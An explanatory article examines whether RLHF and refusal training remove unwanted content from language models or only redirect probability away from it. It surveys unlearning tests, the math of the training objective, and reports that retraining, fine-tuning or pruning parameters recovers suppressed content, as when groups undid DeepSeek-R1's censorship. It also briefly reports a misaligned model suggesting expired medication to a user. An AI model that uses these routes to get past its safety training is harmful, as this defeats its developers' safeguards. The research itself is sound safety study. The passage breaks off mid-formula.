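# Does RLHF remove unwanted content from language models or only redirect probability away from it?

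## How refusal training and RLHF change a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developers judge harmful. Developers apply both after the model has learned most of what it knows from a very large body of text. Afterwards, the model produces less of certain content, such as insults or instructions for doing harm. The training may have removed whatever in the model produced that content, or it may have left it in place and shifted probability towards other answers.

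### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which researchers have often used to study this question, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama Team, 2024). At each step they therefore compute 128,000 probabilities that add up to one, so lowering some means raising others.

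The probabilities of single tokens also fix the probability of a whole answer, because they multiply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the product in this way:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x is a text of T tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. If further training lowers the first probability to 0.005 and leaves the other two unchanged, the answer becomes a hundred times less likely, at 0.0018. But if the first token were already there, the model would be just as likely as before to complete the answer.

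Models get their probabilities from pretraining. A model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the token that actually comes next in a text more probable. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer it. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the web.

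Models also pick up unwanted content through imitation. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), points out that the pretraining objective favours imitating whatever the text contains, including things people would prefer a model not to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, similarly objects that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers do filter the text. Meta, for example, removed sites that ranked as harmful under its own safety standards and known adult domains, and counted "dirty words" to find adult sites that its block lists had missed. Such filters catch the worst sources, but they can hardly catch every ordinary page that quotes an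 insult, explains a poison or repeats a stereotype.

### Three kinds of unwanted content

Korbak sorts the resulting failures into offensive language, privacy breaches, falsehoods and social bias. For the question of removal, it is more useful to divide unwanted content slightly differently, into factual knowledge, stylistic tendencies and associations, because researchers test for each in a different way and the results may differ.

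Hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, consists of facts, so exam questions can test for it. A model that lacks a fact can only guess the answer, no matter how the question is worded.

Toxicity is a stylistic tendency to write insults, profanity or threats. It involves no secret information, and a model that knew nothing about toxic language would be worse at harmless tasks such as forum moderation, which requires recognising insults but not writing them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same distinction for programming. A coding assistant should understand common mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write better code than the average in its training data. Developers may therefore not want to remove toxic content from a model completely.

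Associations are statistical ties between ideas, such as between an occupation and a gender, or between a topic and a political side. They can bias a text even when no single sentence would seem objectionable to a reader. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives an example from the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. When the prompt was the opening of a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The Instruct model, which is the base model after further training by Meta, introduced the Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Both outputs draw on knowledge of the organisation, but they differ in stance.

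A result for one kind of unwanted content may not carry over to another. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model that Ouyang and colleagues started from. But it did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of social bias.

### The stages after pretraining

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. The classic recipe, which Ouyang and colleagues used, has three stages.

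Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts paired with such examples. As in pretraining, the objective is to make the next token more probable, but the text now consists of example answers to requests. Refusal training can begin here, with examples that decline harmful requests.

Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Contractors compared several answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The usual formula ties the score r to the choice:

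probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to about 88%. As Lambert notes, comparisons, unlike demonstrations, also show the model what to avoid, so training can include an insult or a compliant answer to a dangerous request as the rejected response in a pair.

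In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Nobody writes or ranks anything at this point. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

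The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, with answers weighted by their new probability. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

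Korbak argues that without the penalty, the best solution would be a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so its scores would be unreliable for a model that had moved far from its starting point. The penalised objective also has an exact mathematical solution, which is directly relevant to whether this kind of training can reduce any answer's probability to zero.

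Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without having the model generate answers during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and adjusts the parameters so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other, with both measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Because the objective depends only on relative probability, the preferred answer can itself become less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred answer falls faster. Meta's team added an extra term to its version of DPO partly to prevent this.

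### What "RLHF" covers in practice

Lambert observes that the name RLHF now covers several overlapping approaches, and Llama 3.1 is an example. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as the methods behind the tuned versions, but the technical report describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, typically between 10 and 30, a reward model picks the best, and the next round of fine-tuning uses it as a demonstration. So Meta trained a reward model but did not use it for reinforcement learning, which Tam says is absent from every stage of Llama 3.1's post-training. The team did try PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

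Experiments on this model are evidence about preference training, the wider family that includes RLHF and DPO. A model trained with PPO might behave differently, as Tam acknowledges. Comparing the base model with the Instruct model also measures the effect of all post-training at once, including millions of synthetic examples that Meta added to improve coding and other skills, so the comparison cannot by itself show that the preference stage caused a change.

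Post-training used to be small next to pretraining, which is one reason to suspect that it leaves most of a model unchanged. Even for R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, or about 5%, by Lambert's figures. A 2023 paper, *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, and alignment only teaches them which formats to use with people. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general account. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. In his judgement, the view that post-training merely draws out what a base model already holds fits recipes that use little compute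 better than the compute-heavy ones now common at the leading companies. Those companies no longer publish their full recipes, and most do not release their models' parameters, so research on what happens inside a model relies heavily on open models such as Llama 3.1.

### What goes on inside the model

Training changes a model's parameters, which then stay fixed while people use it. The model also has internal states, which it computes afresh for every input. Much of the evidence on whether RLHF removes unwanted content comes from examining these states.

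```
"The Heritage Foundation promotes"
      |
      |   each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers
      v
  layer 1      computes something from the lists,
      |        adds the result to them
      v
  layer 2      does the same
      |
     ...       (the running lists are the residual stream)
      |
      v
  layer 32
      |
      v
  output layer turns the last token's list into 128,000 scores
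      |
      v
  a probability for every possible next token
```

The running list of 4,096 numbers at each token is called the residual stream. Each of the 32 layers adds to it, so later layers work from the sum of everything that came before. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so that the list at "promotes" can reflect the words "Heritage Foundation". The other part works on each token separately and contains 14,336 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current list, then adds its own fixed pattern to the list, scaled by that number. The model has about 459,000 neurons in total.

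Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers also look for directions. A direction is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the residual stream's state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the state points in that direction. Tam used a direction at layer 18 along which the states for tweets by Republican members of Congress score higher than those for tweets by Democrats. A probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction. Steering means adding the direction to the state while the model runs to see whether the text changes.

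A learned feature is also a direction, but researchers don't choose its topic in advance. They train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each internal state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 directions, of which 64 could be active at a time. One responded most strongly to tweets attacking Joe Biden. Another responded to numbered points and cited sources on any subject. A person wrote these descriptions after reading the tweets that activated each feature most, so they are interpretations and can be wrong.

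On this picture, a state in the middle layers could carry a political slant or a hazardous fact that never reaches the output. The claim examined here is that refusal training and RLHF work largely this way, making unwanted content improbable while leaving in place the structure that can produce it. Tam defends a version of this claim for political leaning in Llama 3.1. Tam argues that training disconnected partisan structure from the output without removing it, and suggests that the same may hold for other values.

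## What removal and redirection mean, and what each predicts

Tam's conclusion assumes that someone testing the model could tell disconnection from removal. The model's ordinary answers are not enough for this.

Removal means the structure that produced some content is gone, so restoring the content takes as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Redirection means the content becomes less probable, but the structure that can produce it survives. Disconnection is a form of redirection in which the model still represents the content internally, but the content no longer drives its output.

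Researchers can rarely point to the structure itself, because it usually extends over many parameters, so the cost of getting the content back stands in for it. Write C(M) for the amount of further training, in examples or steps, that a model M needs before it produces the content at some agreed rate. If training removed the content, then

C(trained model) ≈ C(comparable model that never had the content)

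If training only redirected it, the left side is much smaller. Values in between suggest that part of the structure is gone.

The comparison comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose specified data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use a strict definition in which the updated model must be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one that the same procedure trains from scratch without the data to be forgotten. They class refusal training as alignment, not unlearning. Preference training does not start from a list of documents to forget. Developers want fewer insults, whichever web pages the insults came from, so a test for removed content has to be looser, but it can still compare the model with one trained without that content.

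*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability. It might delete the capability, cover it with a small transformation (a "wrapper"), or strengthen another capability that the model uses instead. Only deletion is removal, and the other two are forms of redirection.

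### Three models with the same refusal

Three models could all refuse to explain how to make a certain poison for different reasons, so the refusal alone doesn't show whether the recipe was removed. In a case of removal, the model has lost the recipe and would have to learn it again. In a case of redirection, the model still has the recipe and an intact path to the output, but a refusal is now the more probable way to begin. If someone supplied the opening words of a real answer, the model would complete it correctly. In a case of disconnection, the model's internal states still encode the ingredients, but later layers no longer turn them into words.

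Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a real case of this kind in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's. But when the team trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster at every learning rate they tried. A third model, trained from random parameters to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since the models' outputs were practically identical before the Korean training, the difference must have come from what the bilingual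 model's parameters had kept.

According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), small changes near a model's output can distort its test scores while its internal features stay intact.

### "Never" and "usually"

Some people claim that preference training never removes anything. A weaker claim is that it usually leaves most of the structure in place.

Statements close to the strong claim tend to be made in passing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that fine-tuning can modify a model's behaviour, but that the pretrained model's fundamental capabilities, such as the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". Lee, Foote and colleagues write in their introduction that methods such as RLHF "leave the underlying capabilities intact". Both statements are unqualified, whereas *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses similar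 words about toxicity in one small model, GPT-2 medium.

Jain and colleagues make the weaker claim, that fine-tuning "rarely alters" underlying capabilities. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) supports it by comparing base and instruction-tuned models and finding that directions in the output layer that correspond to problematic vocabulary persisted through RLHF. The paper cites Mukherjee and colleagues' figure that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of parameters, and argues that such a sparse, small change is unlikely to turn the layer's main directions very far. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters.

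This evidence is weaker than it may seem. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 5–30% is 400 million to 2.4 billion parameters, which is more than enough to delete a few facts. And a direction that persists in the output layer shows only that the model can still write certain words, not that it still tends to.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues against a third idea that is easy to confuse with both claims, namely that RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core. Lin points out that RLHF changes the same parameters that encode a model's knowledge and skills, and that the core was never neutral because pretraining text has its own biases. This seems right, but it isn't evidence against redirection, because training can change parameters throughout a model and still leave enough of the old structure for the content to return easily.

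### Why every test needs a never-exposed control

If a model produces insults again after training on a few hundred examples, it may have retained them all along or learned them again from the examples. To tell which, researchers need a never-exposed control, which is a comparable model trained without the insults.

Jain and colleagues included a control in their experiments on small models that write simple children's stories. Some of the models had learned to write plot twists and then went through fine-tuning meant to stop this. The control had never trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to count how many stories had one. They tested six fine-tuned models, and the table compares one of them with the control.

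| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, fine-tuned model | Stories with a twist, never-exposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The evidence that the fine-tuned model kept something is its head start over the control at 30 and 300 steps, which all six fine-tuned models had. A reader who looked only at the last row would conclude that it had kept nothing, and one who looked only at the model's own column would conclude that it had kept everything. In the first row, the control is at 12% rather than zero, perhaps because ordinary stories sometimes take a turn that the classifier counts as a twist.

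Other tests need the control for other reasons. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a low probability has to be compared with the control's. A model may answer an indirect question correctly by making a sensible guess. A probe is itself trained and can learn to rely on related words, which is why Jain and colleagues also used models pretrained without twists to set a floor for probe accuracy. In steering, the direction that a researcher adds may itself introduce the content.

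The control also shows that a lower score does not always mean more has been removed. A model that lacks the facts should get about 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that scored 5% over many questions would almost certainly be using the right answers to avoid them. Yoon and colleagues similarly note that when a measure compares a model's answer with a reference text, a blanket refusal can push the score towards zero, whereas a model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers.

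A proper control is expensive, though. Models are usually exposed to unwanted content during pretraining, so the control needs its own pretraining run on filtered text, which few groups have done. The base model can't be the control because it was trained on the unwanted content. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before that content was introduced, if researchers state what the substitute fails to capture.

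Somebody also has to decide what to filter. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. Deleting the copyrighted images a developer finds may leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, while deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. A filter that is too narrow leaves some of the content in the control, which then relearns it quickly, so redirection can be mistaken for removal. If the filter is too wide, the control also lacks the surrounding knowledge and relearns slowly, which can make removal look like redirection.

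### Predictions for each test

With a suitable control, the hypotheses predict different results. "The control" in the table always means the never-exposed one.

| Test | Removal | Redirection, path to output intact | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Same as the control, even after the opening words of an answer | Low on ordinary prompts, but above the control once an answer has begun | Near the control throughout |
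| Indirect questions | No better than the control | Better than the control on questions that training did not cover | Near the control, unless a question draws on some other path |
| Probes | Read no more than in the control | Read more than in the control | Read more than in the control |
| Steering | No more effect than in the control | Brings the content back | Little effect, although it worked in the base model |
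| Retraining cost | Equal to the control's | Far below the control's | Below the control's, since the model only has to relearn the link |

No single test separates all three. Output probabilities can look the same under removal and disconnection, and a probe doesn't show whether the path to the output still works. The clearest sign of disconnection is that a probe succeeds but steering along the same direction fails. Steering along that direction must have worked in the base model, though, because a probe can also find a direction that never influenced the text.

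### Hard cases

A model that declines to repeat a slur has to recognise the slur. Bogen and colleagues make this point about copyright, arguing that a system that withholds pictures of Spiderman probably needs to have learned what Spiderman looks like. A separate filter could hold that knowledge, but a model that refuses without one needs to hold it itself. Detecting slurs in such a model with a probe therefore proves little about whether RLHF removed them, since good refusal training would preserve the information the probe detects. Researchers should instead test for the tendency to write slurs, and state in advance that this is the content they mean.

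A model can infer a removed fact from other facts it retains. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model from scratch without one person's records. A user then supplies that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about their health from what it learned about similar people. This still counts as successful removal under the definition, because a control model never exposed to the records would make the same inference. Producing the fact counts against removal only if the model does better than the control.

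Removal and redirection are harder to tell apart when the content is a disposition, such as a tendency to write fraudulent emails. A fraudulent email from a "bank" takes a formal style, urgency and some idea of how banks write, all of which also go into honest letters, so training could at most remove the tendency to combine them for fraud. But a control model never trained on fraudulent emails would still have the parts, and might learn to combine them from a handful of examples. C would then be small for both models, and retraining could hardly distinguish removal from redirection. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how easily a model can acquire a disposition. Following an earlier experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, only on insecure code. Afterwards, 29.5% of its answers to unrelated, open-ended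 questions were misaligned. In one, it suggested expired medication to a user who was bored.

A person can know an insult and never use it, without struggling to hold it back. Similarly, after redirection, a model can retain the structure behind unwanted content without being about to produce it. For toxic language, such a model may be exactly what developers want. However, a stranger who has the model's weights can copy and retrain it, which is not possible with a person.

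### What success and failure prove

One successful recovery shows that the content was not removed, provided that the control does not recover it as easily. This result applies only to that content in that model, and some of the structure may still have been lost. Failed recoveries make removal more likely but cannot prove it, because a better prompt, probe or training run might have succeeded. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore retrained their models at several learning rates and used the most successful run.

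Repeated sampling can put an upper limit on how often a model produces the content. If the model produces it with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it in none of K independent attempts is (1 − p)^K. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/K, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses for tasks a model never solves. After 128 failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts, and the result would apply only to the prompts that the researchers sampled from.

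Retraining can fail to bring a behaviour back for a different reason. He and colleagues went on to suppress the misaligned behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B. They used a form of reinforcement learning that also starts partway through bad answers, so the model practises recovering from them. The share of misaligned answers fell to about 1% and stayed below 2% while the team retrained the model on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, the same retraining brought the share back up to almost 15%.

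The more durable result shows why needing much more retraining than the control is not especially strong evidence of removal. Insecure code had given the original model the behaviour, so if suppression had simply restored the earlier state, the same kind of data should have had a similar effect again. It had very little effect, which suggests that the new training added resistance. The old structure behind that resistance could be gone or intact.

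One confirmed removal would refute the strong claim that RLHF never removes unwanted content, but confirming one would require showing that a model matches its control on every test anyone can devise. The strong claim is therefore hard to refute even if it is false, and a long list of successful recoveries is much better evidence that RLHF usually fails to remove content than that it never does.

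### Open weights and closed models

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so people with modest resources can recover content that training only redirected probability away from. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists three ways dormant capabilities become a risk: a leak, as with the image generator Stable Diffusion; an open release, as with Llama 2; and a service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5.

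Lin describes attempts to undo censorship in DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained to refuse certain political questions or answer them with the party line. Some groups fine-tuned the model on factual answers, and it refused less. On its own, this result could reflect new learning, since the training examples contained the facts. Other groups edited or compressed the model to remove the parameters most associated with censorship, and they report that it then answered sensitive questions without refusing. If those answers were accurate, this is better evidence of redirection, because removing parameters is unlikely to add facts about Chinese history.

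Redirection may be good enough for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune. Users reach only the outputs, and the company can add filters and watch for misuse, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* recommends directly after noting that the capabilities remain latent. Yoon and colleagues agree that not answering is often enough when the aim is to control outputs. But redirection may not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove particular data, as Bogen and colleagues warn. It also depends on the company keeping the parameters secret, and outsiders can check very little of this. Lin notes that when a closed system refuses, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model's parameters or a filter.

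## What the training objective implies

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's parameters, but they know roughly what RLHF maximises, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The distribution over answers that maximises this quantity can be derived mathematically. Real training doesn't quite reach that distribution, but the distribution shows what training pushes towards and whether anything in the objective calls for removing content.

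### The best distribution over answers

Take a single prompt. Write ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) for the probability under the trained model, and r(y) for the answer's reward. The quantity to maximise is

sum over y of p(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of p(y) × log(p(y) / ref(y))

where the probabilities p(y) must add up to one. At the best distribution, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so a sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Adding one to answer y changes the total at the rate

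r(y) − β × log(p(y) / ref(y)) − β

Setting this rate to the same constant for every answer and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the full proof. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the formula shows that this kind of training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward". A policy here is just a model's distribution over answers.

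Any answer that has nonzero probability in the reference model keeps some probability. As p(y) shrinks, the term −β × log(p(y) / ref(y)) grows without limit, so at some point returning a little probability to y raises the total, unless y's reward is minus infinity. An answer that had zero probability in the reference model also stays at zero, however high its reward.

Answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B cancels Z and leaves

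p(A) / p(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

When the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the optimum changes the total probability of a group of equally rewarded answers but not which of them are more likely than others.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and the reference model can answer in three ways. It gives a harmful answer with probability 0.60, a refusal with probability 0.05, and a neutral answer, such as the poison's history, with probability 0.35. The reward model scores the harmful answer −4, the refusal 2, and the neutral answer 0.

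With β at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e^−4 (about 0.018), e^2 (about 7.4) and 1, which gives 0.011, 0.369 and 0.350. Dividing each by their sum, 0.730, gives the new probabilities. Halving β doubles every exponent.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −4 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.00007 |
| Refusing | 2 | 0.05 | 0.506 | 0.886 |
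| Neutral | 0 | 0.35 | 0.479 | 0.114 |

The neutral answer gains probability at β = 1 and loses it at β = 0.5, although its reward is the same in both cases. Rewards affect the probabilities only through their differences, and a smaller β increases the effect of the refusal's higher reward.

At β = 1 the harmful answer has become 40 times less likely, and a single sample will probably not contain it. But the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent samples is 1 − (1 − 0.015)^100, or about 78%. At β = 0.5 it is about 0.7%. A developer who tests each prompt once could easily conclude that the model at β = 1 no longer gives harmful answers.

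The harmful answer could be either an accurate recipe or a botched one, with reference probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. If the reward model scores both at −4, because both comply with the request, their probabilities at β = 1 become about 0.0113 and 0.0038. The accurate recipe is still three times as likely as the botched one, so when the ideal model gives a recipe, the recipe is accurate just as often as before training. If the reward model also penalised accuracy, scoring the accurate recipe at −5 and the botched one at −4, the ratio would fall from 3:1 to about 1.1:1.

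### Preference training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned to a set of possibilities before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. In this interpretation, the reference model is the prior and e^(r(y)/β) measures how well each text y fits the evidence. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the interpretation to training where the reward comes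 from an automatic correctness check instead of a model of human preferences.

Bayesian updating rules something out completely only if the evidence is impossible under it. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that does this for a dialogue system that must never curse. It assigns zero probability to every text with a curse word and rescales the probabilities of all other texts proportionally. A finite reward never produces such a target. In the poison example, banning harmful answers this way would leave refusals at 0.125 and neutral answers at 0.875.

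Korbak and colleagues also point out that a developer can approach the same target without training the model, by changing how a program draws answers from it. The simplest way is to filter the answers. In the poison example, a program could draw answers from the unchanged reference model and keep every refusal, 13.5% of the neutral answers and about one in 400 of the harmful ones. It would discard nine answers in ten, and those it kept would have exactly the probabilities in the table for β = 1. Everything in the model that produced harmful answers would remain intact, so redirecting probability is enough to reach the optimum.

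The objective favours redirection over complete removal, but by so little that the difference would hardly affect training. At β = 1, the optimal model gives an accurate recipe about 1% of the time, which a model without the recipe could not do. At the same β, the objective is −2.3 for the reference model, −0.314 at the optimum, and −0.329 for the best distribution that never gives a harmful answer. In general, eliminating an answer that has probability p at the optimum lowers the objective by −β × log(1 − p), which is about 0.015 at β = 1 and about 0.00003 at β = 0.5.

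Prompts where the same knowledge is useful probably matter more. If a model lost its knowledge of chemistry, it would answer students' questions worse, which would lower its reward. Its answers would also differ more from the reference model's, which would raise the KL penalty. Both effects protect knowledge with legitimate uses, but they do much less to preserve an insult or a threat that would never be useful in a harmless answer.

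### Where in an answer training applies pressure

The optimum is where training would end if it succeeded completely. The parts of an answer that change along the way depend on gradients. The gradient of a quantity measures how much that quantity would change with a small change in each parameter, and every training step moves the parameters along the gradient or against it.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises λ times expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and λ in place of 1/β. Suppose that every answer that begins with "Sure" turns out harmful, with a harm score of 1, every answer that begins with "Sorry" scores 0, and the model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time. For a parameter that only raises the score of one token against another, the gradient of expected harm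 is

P(first token) × P(second token) × (expected harm after the first − expected harm after the second)

For "Sure" against "Sorry" this is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0), or 0.09, so training will make "Sure" less likely. After "Sure", the model might continue with the right ingredient or a wrong one. Both answers get a harm score of 1, so the difference and the gradient are zero, and the harm score does not train the model to forget the right ingredient.

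Young proves the general version. The gradient of expected harm at each position is the covariance between the expected harm once that token is known and the token's score function. The score function is the direction of parameter change that makes the token more likely. If harm no longer depends on which token comes next, the covariance is zero. The harm horizon is Young's term for the last position where harm still depends on the token. Later positions receive no gradient from the harm score.

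Where the training pressure on a position is neither full nor zero, the size of the gradient depends on harm information, Young's term for the average variance in expected harm that the position's token accounts for. Harm information summed over all positions equals the total variance of the harm score. In the example, that total is 0.09, all of it at the first token. The gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information. For small λ, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model at that position is at most proportional to the harm information itself. This would explain why measured changes concentrate in the first few tokens of an answer.

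Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce alignment that reaches deep into an answer, however well they are optimised. This conclusion depends on harm being settled early in the answer, which in turn depends on both the text and how it is scored. If a reward model gave a botched recipe a better score than an accurate one, the score would depend on the ingredients, and training would then act on them. Harm may also be settled later when an answer that begins with "Sure" turns into a warning halfway through. Young's analysis also treats harm as fixed and known, and considers one prompt at a time.

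A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, uses the same parameters at every position, so a change that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start will also disturb later tokens. Young shows in an appendix that these late changes are uncorrelated with harm. This follows from the definition, because nothing can correlate with a harm score that is already settled. If the disturbance replaced the right ingredient with a wrong one, the score would not change and the proof would still hold. The theorem therefore shows that training does not target the knowledge behind a harmful answer, but it does not show that the knowledge survives.

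To extend training to later positions in an answer, Young proposes an extra penalty at every position where the model fails to turn back from a harmful answer. Beyond the harm horizon, the solution has the same exponential form as before. If the base model has a 1% probability of turning back at some position, a penalty of weight 5 raises it to 60%. This is a large change in behaviour, but it still comes from reweighting the base model's probabilities.

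### Later tokens that the model already predicts

Refusal training often uses written examples instead of a harm score, and that case needs a different explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) starts from the fact that a model tends to continue a text the way it began. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a 5% probability as the first word of an answer, but gives "help" a 99% probability after "Sorry, I can't". Training pushes up the score of each token in an example by an amount equal to one minus the token's current probability. The push is 0.95 for "Sorry" and 0.01 for "help", so the model mostly learns how to begin a refusal.

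Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of each token after the first few, supervised fine-tuning and DPO with small enough training steps both leave predictions at later positions close to the base model's. This matters for removal when the rejected answer in a DPO pair is harmful. Once such an answer is under way, the base model already assigns high probability to its continuation, so the tokens that contain the dangerous details contribute little to the gradient, and training mostly changes the opening.

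Measurements by Lyu and colleagues show that the assumption of near-certainty is too strong. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but they claim only a soft version of the assumption, arguing that levels around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language because the same thing can be said in many ways. At 0.5, the push on a single token is still about half as strong as on an unexpected opening word, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. These pushes may largely cancel over many examples if the base model's uncertainty matches the real variety of refusals, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

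Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead argue that the training signal weakens at later positions, partly because late tokens affect fewer predictions than early ones. They consider safety training incomplete at those positions and propose extra training to finish it. On Young's account, more of the same training would achieve nothing, because the objective never included the missing signal.

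### A theorem about surviving components

If some harmful behaviour keeps a small probability, the next question is how much that matters when users can put any text in front of the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address this with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treats the model's distribution as a mixture of two:

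model = α × ill-behaved component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component

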